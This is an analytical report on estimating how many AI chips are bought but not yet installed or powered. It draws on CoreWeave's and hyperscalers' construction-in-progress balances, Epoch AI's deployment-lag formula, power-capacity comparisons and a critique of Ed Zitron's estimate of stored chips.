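| CoreWeave, late 2025 | Developer late with a leased site | Revenue forecast cut by $100 million to $200 million; no count of GPUs | Into 2026 |
| Digital Realty and Stack, Santa Clara, November 2025 | Utility short of power | Nearly 100 MW of empty buildings; no stored chips reported | Possibly until 2028 |
| Amazon, from August 2026 | Too little power at some sites | $5 billion of racks expected in August, then $3 billion a month; no figure for the amount in storage | No figure |

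## What company accounts show about equipment not yet in service

Amazon's leaked emails give the value of racks due to arrive in a month. Company accounts come closer to measuring a stockpile, because they give the value of what a company owned on the last day of a quarter, including equipment not yet in use. They are also more reliable than an executive's remark, since listed companies must publish them and auditors check the annual ones. But they do not list stored chips separately.

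### Whose accounts a chip passes through

The company that owns an uninstalled chip reports it in its accounts. The chip appears first in Nvidia's inventory, often then in a server maker's, and finally in a cloud company's property and equipment. The cloud company lists it under construction in progress, which holds the cost of assets not yet ready for use.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes server assembly as much harder to trace than chip design or manufacturing, because a server has so many components. It lists Dell, HPE and Lenovo among the companies that sell servers under their own brands, and Quanta, Wiwynn, Inventec and Foxconn among those that build them for others. Most Nvidia chips seem to pass through companies like these. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia earned only about 20% of its data center revenue from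 selling complete H100 servers. The server makers' combined inventories also include ordinary servers, laptops and phones.

Nvidia's own inventory includes wafers, memory and half-built chips as well as finished GPUs. Analysts often convert inventory into days by dividing it by the daily cost of goods sold. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's revenue from computing products at $111 billion for the nine months to October 2025, or about $12 billion every 30 days. At a gross margin of 75%, those goods cost Nvidia about $3 billion to make, so 30 days of inventory would be worth about $3 billion. Those 30 days of inventory could be either a month's output of GPUs with nowhere to be installed or the memory and wafers needed for next month's production.

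Supply commitments are an even weaker measure of stored chips, because they are promises to buy components that suppliers may not have made yet. When an export ban forces Nvidia to write down its inventory, the reported value falls even though the chips still exist.

Inventory figures also can't be added to construction in progress, because Nvidia records inventory at what it cost to make, while its customers record equipment at what they paid for it. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the GPU in a GB200 rack, costs about $6,400 to make. At that cost, $1 billion of Nvidia's inventory would be about 156,000 B200s if all of it were finished GPUs. In a cloud company's accounts, $1 billion of racks at $3 million each would contain 24,000. Some of the difference is the cost of the rack's other components, but most of it is profit for Nvidia and its partners. A shipment that barely changed Nvidia's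 inventory could greatly increase its customer's construction in progress.

### What construction in progress includes

On CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Nitin Agrawal, the GPU cloud company's chief financial officer, defined construction in progress as "infrastructure not yet in service" and said the company leaves it out of its reported capital expenditure until it is deployed.

CoreWeave capitalizes interest on "the construction of data centers and purchases of related technology equipment", according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with the American securities regulator for the three months to March 2026. Capitalizing interest means adding it to the recorded cost of the asset instead of counting it as an expense straight away. CoreWeave capitalized $97 million of interest that quarter, up from $13 million a year earlier.

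Companies don't depreciate construction in progress. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its useful life, starting when the asset is ready for use. Construction in progress would therefore normally include GPUs in a warehouse and GPUs installed in a data hall that is waiting for a substation. It normally would not include idle GPUs, because they are ready for use and their owners have begun to depreciate them.

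American companies must include spending on equipment not yet in service in their total property and equipment, but accounting rules don't specifically require them to show it separately. iTiger's *For Investors, "Data Center Construction Costs" Are a "Financial Black Box"* compares what the largest cloud companies disclosed for 2024. The figures for the previous year are calculated from the growth rates it gives.

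| Company | Not yet in service, end of 2024 | One year earlier | Share of net fixed assets, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $50.6 billion | $35 billion | 30% |
| Amazon | $46.4 billion | $29 billion | 18% |
| Meta | $26.8 billion | $24 billion | 22% |

Microsoft gave no comparable figure. It disclosed $32.1 billion of commitments to data center projects, which is money it had promised to spend, not the value of assets it owned. GlobeSt's *Inside the Black Box of AI Construction* (2025) gives the same figures for Alphabet and Amazon and notes that Microsoft disclosed less.

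The three balances add up to about $124 billion. Nvidia's worldwide data center revenue for the year to January 2025 was $115 billion, according to Epoch AI. Three customers could not credibly have been holding more than a year of those sales uninstalled, so a large part of the balances must have been land, buildings, electrical equipment and other kinds of server, and in Amazon's case presumably also warehouses for its retail business. iTiger says companies often buy GPUs during construction and so often include them in these totals, but it doesn't give their share.

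The 2024 balances are also too old to measure the shortages of 2026. Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was well above its total balance of assets not yet in service at the end of 2024.

### How leases change the figures

A cloud company that leases its data centers does not usually record the cost of building them, because the landlord does. Moody's Ratings, a credit rating agency, found that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had $662 billion of data center leases that had not yet begun and so were not on their balance sheets, Fortune (2026) reports.

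Once such a lease begins, how a company records it depends on the type of lease. Most of CoreWeave's are operating leases, which it records as "right-of-use assets", separate from property and equipment. These assets came to $10.2 billion in March 2026. A finance lease is closer to a purchase, and CoreWeave includes its $500 million of finance-lease assets in property and equipment. It had also signed another $40.7 billion of leases that had not started. That total excludes a 525-megawatt site for which it expects to pay about $19 billion over sixteen years.

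Two companies with the same number of racks waiting for the same kind of building can report very different balances for construction in progress. If one is constructing the building itself, its balance includes the concrete and transformers as well as the racks. The balance of a company that leases most of its space is a better guide to its chips, but it still includes some construction. CoreWeave, for example, expected to spend between $900 million and $1.6 billion by 2028 on equipment that its landlords require it to install.

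### CoreWeave's balance, quarter by quarter

| Date | Construction in progress | Change in the quarter | Share of net property and equipment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | $4.1 billion | n/a | n/a | Arithmetic on the September figure |
| 30 September 2025 | $6.9 billion | +$2.8 billion (68%) | n/a | Statement by Agrawal |
| 31 December 2025 | $9.4 billion | +$2.5 billion (36%) | 31% | Disclosure in the 10-Q |
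| 31 March 2026 | $9.6 billion | +$0.2 billion (2%) | 26% | Disclosure in the 10-Q |
| 30 June 2026 | about $12 billion | about +$2 billion | about 25% | Estimate |

The estimate for June 2026 starts from the $46.7 billion of property and equipment reported in Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold-out capacity as revenue more than doubles* (2026), which is $10.3 billion more than in March, after depreciation. The Business Times' *CoreWeave targets 2028 profitability as AI demand surges* (2026) gives capital expenditure of $9.4 billion for the quarter, which by CoreWeave's definition covers only equipment it had deployed. Construction in progress therefore rose by approximately the other $0.9 billion plus the quarter's depreciation. Depreciation was at least the $1.1 billion charged in the previous quarter, so the rise was roughly $2 billion or more. The estimate would be wrong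 if CoreWeave had changed its definition of capital expenditure.

The largest rise in the series came in the third quarter of 2025. Agrawal called it "a direct result" of the late data center delivery that also led CoreWeave to lower its revenue forecast. The company therefore probably already owned much of the hardware for that site, although its balance would probably have risen anyway because it was growing so fast. If the $2.8 billion increase had all been GB300 racks at $4 million each, it would have bought 700 racks with about 50,000 GPUs.

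The revenue forecast offers a rough check on that number. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave earned $2.08 billion with an average of $23.8 billion of technology equipment in service, or about 8.7 cents per dollar of equipment. At that rate, the $100 million to $200 million cut from its 2025 forecast is what $1.1 billion to $2.3 billion of equipment, or about 21,000 to 41,000 GPUs, would earn in a full quarter. If the site was late for only part of the quarter, more GPUs would have been affected. The two methods give similar answers, but both depend on the assumed price of a rack.

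CoreWeave's balance of equipment not yet in service grew by another $2.5 billion by December. It then levelled off between January and March, when the company put about $6.8 billion of assets into service and added slightly more than that to the balance. The balance did not fall in any quarter of the series, but its share of property and equipment fell from 31% to 26% because equipment in service grew faster.

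CoreWeave's construction in progress averaged $9.5 billion, and $6.8 billion left it each quarter, so equipment stayed there for about four months on average. That is only slightly longer than the 15 weeks Amazon reportedly needs to install servers. CoreWeave could therefore have had $9.6 billion of equipment not yet in service with few racks in warehouses, because it was installing a great deal of hardware at once.

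The amount of equipment entering service each quarter varies much more than the balance not yet in service. CoreWeave's capital expenditure rose from $9.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $14.5 billion in the third. In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) raised the low end of its full-year forecast, making the range $37 billion to $39 billion, because it expected to deploy infrastructure sooner than planned. Earlier deployment raises the forecast because CoreWeave counts spending when equipment enters service, not when it pays for it. If about $6.8 billion counted in the first quarter, the forecast leaves only $6 billion to $8 billion for the fourth, roughly half of the third quarter's figure. A company can put a large stock of waiting racks into service in one quarter when several buildings open together.

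In March 2026, CoreWeave signed an $8.5 billion loan facility, mainly to buy and install computing equipment. The facility sets a separate date for starting repayments on any data center that misses its delivery requirements. CoreWeave may then have to repay money it borrowed for racks that bring in no revenue, which gives it a strong reason not to leave them idle.

### An upper bound on CoreWeave's uninstalled chips

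The highest possible chip count assumes that CoreWeave's entire $9.58 billion balance on 31 March 2026 was GPU racks, that none had been installed, and that the company paid the lowest plausible price. Epoch AI has collected price estimates for a GB200 NVL72 rack ranging from $2.6 million (HSBC analysts) to $3.5 million (SemiAnalysis). It also cites a report that Apple paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each GB300 rack. The table uses a low and a high price, with 2.53 H100-equivalents per GPU and 142 kilowatts per rack.

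| Assumption | Racks | GPUs | H100e | Server power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole balance is racks at $2.6 million | 3,700 | 265,000 | 670,000 | 520 MW |
| The whole balance is racks at $4 million | 2,400 | 172,000 | 440,000 | 340 MW |
| 85% of the balance is racks at $4 million | 2,000 | 146,000 | 370,000 | 290 MW |

CoreWeave's accounts separate technology equipment from data center equipment and leasehold improvements (work on buildings it rents) only for assets already in service. Technology equipment made up 85% of those assets, and the last row applies the same share to construction in progress. This probably overstates the racks, because building work tends to take longer than installing servers and so stays in the balance longer. Technology equipment presumably also includes storage and network hardware.

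The bound covers racks that CoreWeave had received but not paid for. The company recorded $5.2 billion of accrued purchases at the end of December 2025 and $2.0 billion at the end of March, so it evidently records purchases before it is billed for them. The bound does not cover finished racks that a supplier still owned.

It also assumes current hardware. If CoreWeave had been holding H100s at $22,000 each, the lowest price in Epoch AI's range for 2025, $9.58 billion would have bought about 435,000 of them. That is more chips than in the first row, but less computing power.

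The first row is an upper limit, not a likely value. To reach it, CoreWeave would have needed uninstalled racks requiring about 60% as much power as its whole operation, which had about 850 megawatts in use at the start of 2026.

The chips in storage were probably a small part of this. Construction in progress also includes racks that engineers are connecting or testing. CoreWeave put $5.7 billion of technology equipment into service that quarter, so if installation took eight weeks, about $3.5 billion of equipment would have been at that stage at any time. Subtracting this from the 85% case leaves roughly 83,000 GPUs in storage. At Amazon's 15 weeks, about 28,000 would remain. Neither installation time is CoreWeave's own, and the estimate is very sensitive to the choice. Even so, the likely number in storage is well below the maximum of 265,000 consistent with the accounts alone.

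The same method is of little use for Alphabet or Amazon. Amazon's $46.4 billion at the end of 2024 includes buildings, which outsiders can't separate out. At $2.6 million a rack, the full amount would equal 1.3 million GPUs, which is far too high to be informative.

### Are companies hiding idle chips in these balances?

Critics of these accounts mostly complain that they give investors too little information. Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting consultant and journalist, said that disclosure "is not evolving quickly enough" to meet the demand for information about AI investment, according to GlobeSt. GlobeSt also quotes a description of construction in progress as a "black box". Deep Quarry, an accounting newsletter, objects that companies don't consistently report when they decide a project has been "placed in service", and that investors can't tell how much of the growth in unpaid bills comes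 from construction.

Alphabet's $50.6 billion figure covers assets that were not yet in service, including buildings still under construction. iTiger calls them "unutilized assets", which could be misread as equipment Alphabet had no use for.

The 2024 balances can't confirm or refute Ed Zitron's estimate of stored and unpowered chips, because they predate it by two years and don't separate chips from buildings. A large total for construction in progress in 2026 wouldn't confirm it either.

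Critics have good reason to be suspicious about the timing of depreciation, because a company's profits look better until its equipment enters service. CoreWeave's depreciation in the first quarter of 2026 was about 4% of the cost of its assets in service. Depreciating its $9.5 billion of construction in progress at the same rate would have added about $380 million to its expenses, in a quarter when it reported an operating loss of $144 million. The company also capitalized $97 million of interest instead of recording it as an expense.

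Agrawal said costs were lower, and adjusted operating income higher, than expected in the third quarter of 2025 partly because of the timing of data center deliveries.

Keeping GPUs out of service to improve profits would be a poor strategy. At CoreWeave's rate, a dollar of equipment in service brings in about 8.7 cents of revenue a quarter and adds about 4 cents of depreciation. Electricity, rent and staff use up some of the difference, so the gain from switching a rack on can be small. But the company pays interest on the rack, and the rack ages, whether or not it is running. A manager worried about one quarter's results might be slow to declare a building ready, but would have little reason to keep it closed for a year.

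CoreWeave tells its critics that customers have already bought the capacity. According to The Business Times, the company says it is largely sold out through the next year and that demand is about ten times available capacity. Michael Intrator, its chief executive, said that "customer contracts come first, and investment follows". The company's filing supports him to some extent, since 98% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 came from customers' commitments. Intrator has also responded to the fear, described in Fortune, that older GPUs will quickly lose their value. He told investors in November 2025 that a customer with more than 10,000 H100s had renewed its contract two quarters early, at a price within 5% of the original.

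These are good evidence against the claim that CoreWeave has GPUs nobody wants, but weaker evidence about whether it has chips in storage. A company can sell all its capacity in advance and still have racks waiting for the building where it promised to install them, as CoreWeave probably did in late 2025.

A new American accounting standard will require companies to give more detail about their expenses, including depreciation, in annual reports for years beginning after 15 December 2026. It won't help much in estimating the number of uninstalled chips, because companies don't start to depreciate a chip until it is ready for use. A much smaller change would help more: if companies divided construction in progress into technology equipment and buildings, as CoreWeave already does for its assets in service, outsiders could calculate a far tighter limit on the number of uninstalled chips at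 Amazon or Alphabet.

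## Estimating the stored stock from the delay between sale and installation

A company's accounts can put an upper limit on how many uninstalled chips it holds, but nobody can add up these limits worldwide because most owners don't report chips separately from buildings. Researchers can instead estimate the worldwide number from how fast the stock of chips is growing and the deployment lag, which is the time between a chip's maker recording the sale and the chip entering service.

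Epoch AI estimates a median lag of about one quarter between sale and installation, with a 90% interval of half a quarter to two quarters. The interval reflects uncertainty about the typical lag, not variation between chips. Epoch's researchers wrote in September 2026 that detailed evidence was lacking, and they attributed the delay mainly to assembling the servers and installing them in a data center.

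CoreWeave has given the most specific figures. In May 2025 it disclosed a "~3 month installation time" between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by late 2025 this had fallen to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The May figure matches Epoch AI's median of one quarter.

However, CoreWeave's three months started when the hardware reached CoreWeave. For chips that Nvidia had first sold to a server maker, the full delay between sale and installation in early 2025 was probably longer than three months.

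"Within weeks" is also hard to reconcile with CoreWeave's accounts, in which equipment spent about four months on average under construction in progress in early 2026. Building work accounts for some of that time. CoreWeave may also have been describing only racks that arrive at a finished hall, which would exclude racks like those for the site that its developer delivered late in 2025.

### From a delay to a share

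If a buyer holds H chips today, measured in H100-equivalents, and its holdings multiply by G every year, then a year ago it held H ÷ G. Half a year ago it held H ÷ √G, and L years ago it held H ÷ G^L.

If a buyer's total chip holdings grow by a factor of G each year and every chip takes L years to enter service, the chips in service today are those the buyer held L years ago. They make up G^(−L) of the total, so the share not yet in service is 1 − G^(−L).

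Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so G is 3. With a lag of one quarter, L is 0.25. The share of the stock in service at the end of the year would have been 1 divided by the fourth root of 3 (1.316), or 76%, with the other 24% not yet in service.

The table gives the share not yet in service for three growth rates. Tripling is the 2025 figure. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported growth of 2.6 times in a year. The last column shows a hypothetical buyer with slower growth.

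| Deployment lag | Holdings × 3 a year | Holdings × 2.6 a year | Holdings × 1.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 13% | 11% | 5% |
| One quarter | 24% | 21% | 10% |
| Two quarters | 42% | 38% | 18% |

The share of chips that are uninstalled depends partly on growth, because a fast-growing buyer owns mostly new chips. If holdings triple in a year, two thirds of the chips are less than a year old, compared with one third if holdings grow by half. Two companies whose crews work at the same speed can therefore have different shares of uninstalled chips, and a falling share may only mean that a company is buying more slowly.

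According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at the current rate, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

The formula fails for an owner whose holdings have stopped growing, because G is then 1 and the result is zero. If that owner replaces a fifth of its chips each year, and each replacement takes three months to enter service, new chips equal to about 5% of its holdings are still waiting at any time.

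Epoch AI's researchers mainly wanted to estimate how much computing power AI developers had running, so they didn't need a precise lag. A lag that is accurate enough for that purpose can still give a poor estimate of the chips that aren't running. With threefold annual growth, raising the lag from half a quarter to two quarters cuts the estimate of running chips by about a third but more than triples the estimate of chips that aren't running.

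### The size of the world stock

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing power of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (H100e). It was released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Applying the 24% share to 15 million gives about 3.6 million H100e not yet in service.

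That figure is probably too low for the end of 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million H100e had been sold by the end of September 2025 and about 20 million by the end of the year. The January total probably reflected sales only up to the autumn, since Epoch AI's Nvidia revenue data ended in October. Applying 24% to 20 million gives a stored stock of 4.8 million H100e, equal to the computing power of about 26,000 GB300 racks. A lag of half a quarter would give 2.6 million, and a lag of two quarters would give 8.5 million.

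A simpler version of this estimate does not assume smooth growth. If the lag is one quarter, the chips not yet in service are those sold during the last quarter, which was about 4 million H100e, or 20% of the stock, according to Epoch AI's figures. If the lag is two quarters, only the 12 million H100e sold by the end of June would have been running, leaving 8 million, or 40%. The formula gives similar shares of 24% and 42%. The gap at one quarter may be due to rounding or to slower sales growth late in the year.

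A January 2026 version of Epoch AI's sales table lists about 534,000 H100e sold in the last quarter of 2023 and 1.57 million sold from the start of 2022 through the end of 2023. At a one-quarter lag, 34% of that stock would have been waiting at the end of 2023. The formula gives 35%, because the stock in the table grew about 5.6-fold over the year. Both figures are somewhat too high, since the table leaves out chips sold before 2022. Still, the share waiting was probably larger in late 2023 than in late 2025, unless the lag grew much longer in between.

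The stock itself is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is meant to count chips delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are running, and most of its intervals for individual chips extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. It does not subtract scrapped chips, but even if owners had scrapped every chip in the table sold before 2024, the stock at the end of 2025 would have been only about 8% smaller. It also omits some makers, including Microsoft's and Meta's own chip programs, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

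Most of the waiting chips probably belonged to a few companies or were on their way to them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

By autumn 2026 the stock was much larger. If the 2.6-fold growth covers the year to September, 16 million H100e grew to about 42 million, and a one-quarter lag would leave about 9 million out of service. The racks that Amazon expected to receive early that August come to about 228,000 H100e, roughly 2.5% of those 9 million, so a delivery of that size would be unremarkable.

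The 9 million H100e that a one-quarter lag would leave between sale and service would cost about $200 billion if they were all GB300 racks at $4 million each. The real figure would be lower, because Google's and Amazon's own chips are cheaper. Ed Zitron estimates that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips are in storage or without power, which is at least as much as the value of all the chips in that pipeline. For him to be right, either almost all the chips between sale and service must be stored or unpowered, or the average lag must be well over a quarter.

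The uninstalled share is smaller when measured in chips than in computing power, because the chips still waiting tend to be the newest and most powerful. Huang's figures for sales outside China up to October 2025 amount to 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs, which include those in GB200 and GB300 racks. Blackwells made up 43% of those chips but about 65% of their computing power.

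### Estimates for Meta, Google and Amazon

Epoch AI also publishes an "operational share" for Meta and Google, meaning the proportion of the computing power each company owned that was up and running.

| Company and date | Owned | Running | Operational share | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, end of 2024 | 0.83 million H100e | 0.56 million | 68% | 47–84% |
| Meta, end of 2025 | 2.31 million H100e | 1.72 million | 74% | 62–91% |
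| Google, end of 2024 | 1.36 million H100e | 0.96 million | 71% | 51–85% |
| Google, end of 2025 | 4.98 million H100e | 3.42 million | 69% | 55–88% |

Epoch AI's researchers estimated these figures rather than observing them. For 2025, they applied the assumed lag of half a quarter to two quarters to their own estimates of what each company had bought, and used the resulting share in a larger model. For 2024, the model divided each company's estimated holdings one lag before the end of the year by its holdings at year-end.

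The formula is based on the same reasoning, so it gives similar results. Meta's estimated holdings grew 2.8 times in 2025, which at a one-quarter lag implies that 77% were running. Google's grew 3.7 times, which implies 72%. The two methods agree within a few points, but this does not confirm the formula or the lag, because a wrong lag would shift both results in the same direction. Testing them would require separate counts of the chips delivered to Meta and the chips running there.

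In February 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI uses this as its central estimate of the number delivered by the end of 2025, although it notes that Amazon may have meant chips already in operation. Epoch AI's estimates for the second half of 2025 imply that about 350,000 arrived in the last quarter. If all of those were still waiting to be installed at the end of the year, about 1.05 million would have been running.

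Epoch AI also used satellite data and company statements to estimate that about 1.03 million Trainium2 chips were running at two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi. That leaves almost none for Amazon's own services, or for the other Trainium2 capacity that Anthropic, the main customer, probably had before the two sites opened.

Trainium2s therefore probably entered service in less than three months, unless Amazon counted only running chips in its 1.4 million. The evidence is weak because Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites can be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more, although the Indiana figure is firmer. Amazon also designs the chip and was filling very large sites with it, so a Trainium2 may have entered service faster than an Nvidia GPU that passed through a server maker.

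### When some chips wait a year and others none

The formula assumes that every chip waits equally long, but chips bound for unfinished sites wait longer than others. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with an extreme case in which two thirds of chips spend a year in storage and owners install the rest almost immediately.

Suppose the total stock is 20 million H100e and triples every year. A year ago it was 6.7 million, all of which is now running. Of the 13.3 million bought since then, owners installed a third, 4.4 million, immediately and still have 8.9 million in storage. So 11.1 million are running, or 56% of the stock.

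An analyst who knew only that the median chip waits a year to be installed would conclude that just 6.7 million were running. Using the average wait of eight months would give a better estimate, but it would still be wrong.

| Method | Running | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Following each group of chips | 11.1 million (56%) | 8.9 million (44%) |
| One lag of eight months, the average | 9.6 million (48%) | 10.4 million (52%) |
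| One lag of a year, the median | 6.7 million (33%) | 13.3 million (67%) |

Both shortcuts undercount the running chips for the same reason. Chips that owners install immediately are only a third of purchases, but in this example they make up 60% of running chips. When purchases are growing, the most recent ones are the largest, and the quickly installed part of them is already running.

A milder example is closer to Epoch AI's numbers. Suppose three quarters of chips go into service immediately and the rest wait a year. The average wait is three months, for which the formula gives 24% of the stock waiting, or 4.8 million H100e. The actual figure in this example is a quarter of the past year's purchases, which is 3.3 million H100e, or 17% of the stock. The median wait is zero, so using the median would give an estimate of no waiting chips.

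If chips wait for different lengths of time, the formula overstates the waiting share when the lag is an average, and can be wrong in either direction when it is a median. Companies are more likely to publish something like a median, since they tend to describe how long a normal installation takes. CoreWeave's "within weeks" could be accurate for most of its racks even if a minority wait much longer.

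In some ways, the number of chips waiting matters less than how long each one waits. In the milder example, fewer chips are out of service than the formula gives, but each stays in storage for a year. If every chip waited three months, more would be in storage at any given time, but none would stay there for long.

### How much of the delay is storage

The delay includes assembly, transport, installation and testing as well as time in a warehouse, so some of the chips not yet in service are not in storage.

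The estimate depends on how much of the delay is spent connecting and testing racks, and nobody has published a reliable breakdown. Suppose the delay is 13 weeks, the stock triples each year, and connecting and testing a rack takes the last four weeks. Chips sold in the previous nine weeks, about 17% of the stock, are then not yet fixed in place. If connection and testing take eight weeks instead, the share is 10%. For a stock of 20 million H100e, those shares are 3.5 million and 2 million.

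Even these smaller numbers include chips that suppliers are building into racks and racks in transit. A typical lag can't separate these from chips delayed because no data center can take them. The estimate would be the same whether every chip took 13 weeks of steady work or took six weeks of work and then sat for seven.

The formula is more useful for showing how quickly the worldwide total can change. With steady annual tripling and a constant one-quarter lag, the amount out of service grows by about 32% every three months, from 4.8 million H100e to 6.3 million in the first quarter of the next year. If no chips entered service during those three months, the total would reach 11.1 million, or 42% of the stock at the end of the quarter. That is the upper limit for a single quarter at that rate of sales. A complete worldwide halt is very unlikely, since even the GB200 faults of early 2025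 delayed only part of the new hardware.

The uninstalled stock of one type of chip or one owner can change much faster than the total. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. Even if the lag stayed at one quarter, the stock of TPUs waiting to be installed would have doubled from about 1 million H100e to 2 million between June and September.

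SpaceX's Colossus data centers near Memphis show how much a single owner's share of uninstalled chips can change within months. Epoch AI estimates that they had about 554,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, and that another 110,000 GPUs, worth 278,000 H100e, came online by April 2026. It gives a one in three chance that some of these were already running at the end of December. If SpaceX had received all of them by then but switched none on, a third of the computing power at the two sites would have been idle at the end of December, and none of it by April. The delivery dates are not public.

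Epoch AI argues that lasting installation problems would eventually reduce chip sales, so when Nvidia reports healthy growth, the industry probably hasn't had severe delays recently. Buyers might keep ordering chips they can't install to secure future supply, but not indefinitely. This is a good reason to doubt that a large surplus has been building up for years. It is a weaker one for 2026, because the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was financing some of its customers, which could keep sales up after those buyers would otherwise have stopped. Buyers are also slow to cut orders. If the average lag rose from one quarter to two over a year, the share of chips sitting uninstalled would rise from 24% to 42% while sales were still tripling the stock each year.

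## Comparing chips sold with the power available to run them

Instead of relying on the deployment lag, some analysts add up the power that all the AI chips sold so far would need, subtract the capacity of the AI data centers they know to be running, and attribute the difference to chips without power. SemiAnalysis forecast a power shortage in a similar way in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, using a list of more than 3,500 North American data centers.

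This method makes no assumption about how long a chip waits, so it should count a rack that has sat in a warehouse for a year. However, it subtracts one large, uncertain number from another to get a small one, so the result is sensitive to errors in both. For example, if the chips need 30 gigawatts and 23 gigawatts are running, the gap is 7 gigawatts. If the true need is 10% lower and the running capacity 10% higher, the gap shrinks to less than 2 gigawatts. If both errors go the other way, it grows to more than 12.

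### Three power figures for the same chips

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of each chip sold by the chip's rated power, the most it can draw at full load, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, the network, cooling and power distribution.

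The 2.5 multiplier comes from a data center full of GB200 racks. It matches another Epoch AI estimate, which Singh reports, that GPUs use about 40% of the electricity in a leading AI data center at peak. The chips alone would need 12 gigawatts. IT power, which covers all the computing equipment but not cooling or electrical losses, falls between the chips' power and the data center's total. Epoch AI estimates that IT power is about 1.74 times a chip's rated power for the GB200.

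| What the figure includes | Chips sold by the end of 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The chips alone | 12 GW | Arithmetic: 30 ÷ 2.5 |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | 21 GW | Arithmetic: 12 × 1.74 |
| The whole data center | 30 GW | Epoch AI's estimate |

Companies rarely say whether "capacity" means IT power or power for the whole data center. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts is most likely IT power, but gives a 10% chance that it covers the whole data center. An analyst who subtracted a worldwide total of IT power from the 30 gigawatts would wrongly count 9 gigawatts of chips as unpowered, even if every chip in the world were running.

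Data centers also differ in how much extra power they need for cooling and electrical losses. The 30 gigawatts implies that a whole data center needs about 1.4 times its IT power. Epoch AI uses a range of 1.1 to 1.7 elsewhere, which would put the total between 23 and 36 gigawatts. Zitron's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* gives figures for planned American data centers that imply a ratio of 1.3, which would put the total at 27 gigawatts.

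Comparing the rated power of chips sold with the electricity actually used can also overstate how many chips are unused. Large training runs draw 70% to 80% of the maximum on average, according to Newkirk and colleagues. If that held everywhere, chips rated at 30 gigawatts would draw 21 to 24 gigawatts even with all of them running, and 6 to 9 gigawatts of chips would wrongly appear unused.

### Adding up the capacity that is running

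There appears to be no worldwide count of operating AI data center capacity. The best available figures each cover a single company, and their dates and definitions differ.

Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, quotes a September Bloomberg report that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were "centered on AI-specific chips". He had reached almost the same number, 1.993 gigawatts, from data on about 2.2 million Microsoft GPUs that he and the Guardian obtained from a source. He could not verify whether the data covered all of Microsoft's GPUs or left out some reserved for OpenAI.

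Zitron's figure works out to about 900 watts per GPU. He says most of the GPUs were H100s and H200s, and Epoch AI puts the server power of those at 1,275 watts each. He may have counted only the chips' own rated power, in which case the data centers would need about 5 gigawatts. Bloomberg's figure supports the lower total, unless its reporters also counted only the chips' power.

| Owner | AI capacity | Date | Basis |
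|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.4 GW | End of 2025 | Arithmetic on Epoch AI's model of running chips |
| Microsoft | About 2 GW | September 2026 | Press report quoted by Zitron |
| Meta | 1.8 GW | End of 2025 | Arithmetic on Epoch AI's model of running chips |
| Amazon, Trainium2 only | 1.2 GW | Early 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate for chips delivered |
| SpaceX | 1.0 GW | March 2026 | Company disclosure |
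| CoreWeave | 0.85 GW | Start of 2026 | Company disclosure |

These add up to about 10 gigawatts, or half of the 21 gigawatts of IT power that the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need. The list omits Amazon's Nvidia GPUs, Oracle, China and every smaller cloud company, which account for most of the other half. The Google and Meta figures also depend on a lag that Epoch AI assumed.

Lists of individual sites have the same problem. Epoch AI was still revising its list in November 2026, according to its *AI data centers updates* (2026). It raised its estimate for Meta's Aiken site from 69 to 129 megawatts and added a newly operational 118-megawatt site at Ulanqab. At another site, it cut the estimated number of Huawei Ascend 910C chips from about 101,000 to 23,000 and added other chip types. Chips at a site appear unpowered in the comparison until the site is added to the list.

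The New York Times wrote in July 2026 that about 20 million AI chips were "crammed into" data centers and credited the figure to Epoch AI, according to Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* (2026). But Epoch AI counts chips sold, and some of those had not reached a data center.

### Zitron's $200 billion to $300 billion

Zitron's September 2026 estimate of stored and unpowered chips is the best known of this kind. He argues that Nvidia's revenue growth is "almost entirely the result of speculative purchases" by cloud companies that take years to install what they buy.

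Xataka's *Tras gastar cientos de miles de millones de dólares* describes Zitron's estimate that Nvidia and Broadcom have sold more than $560 billion of AI chips and equipment since the start of 2023, and that about half of it is uninstalled or has no power. He attributes $50 billion to $100 billion of that to Microsoft.

Zitron's argument relies heavily on data centers he could not find. In an earlier article, he looked for the ones Microsoft had announced and concluded that most had barely been started. In *Where Are All The Data Centers?*, he accepts that some capacity is coming online but doubts that it amounts to gigawatts. Microsoft had claimed to be adding about a gigawatt a quarter, which he considers misleading because only 2 gigawatts of its total serve AI chips.

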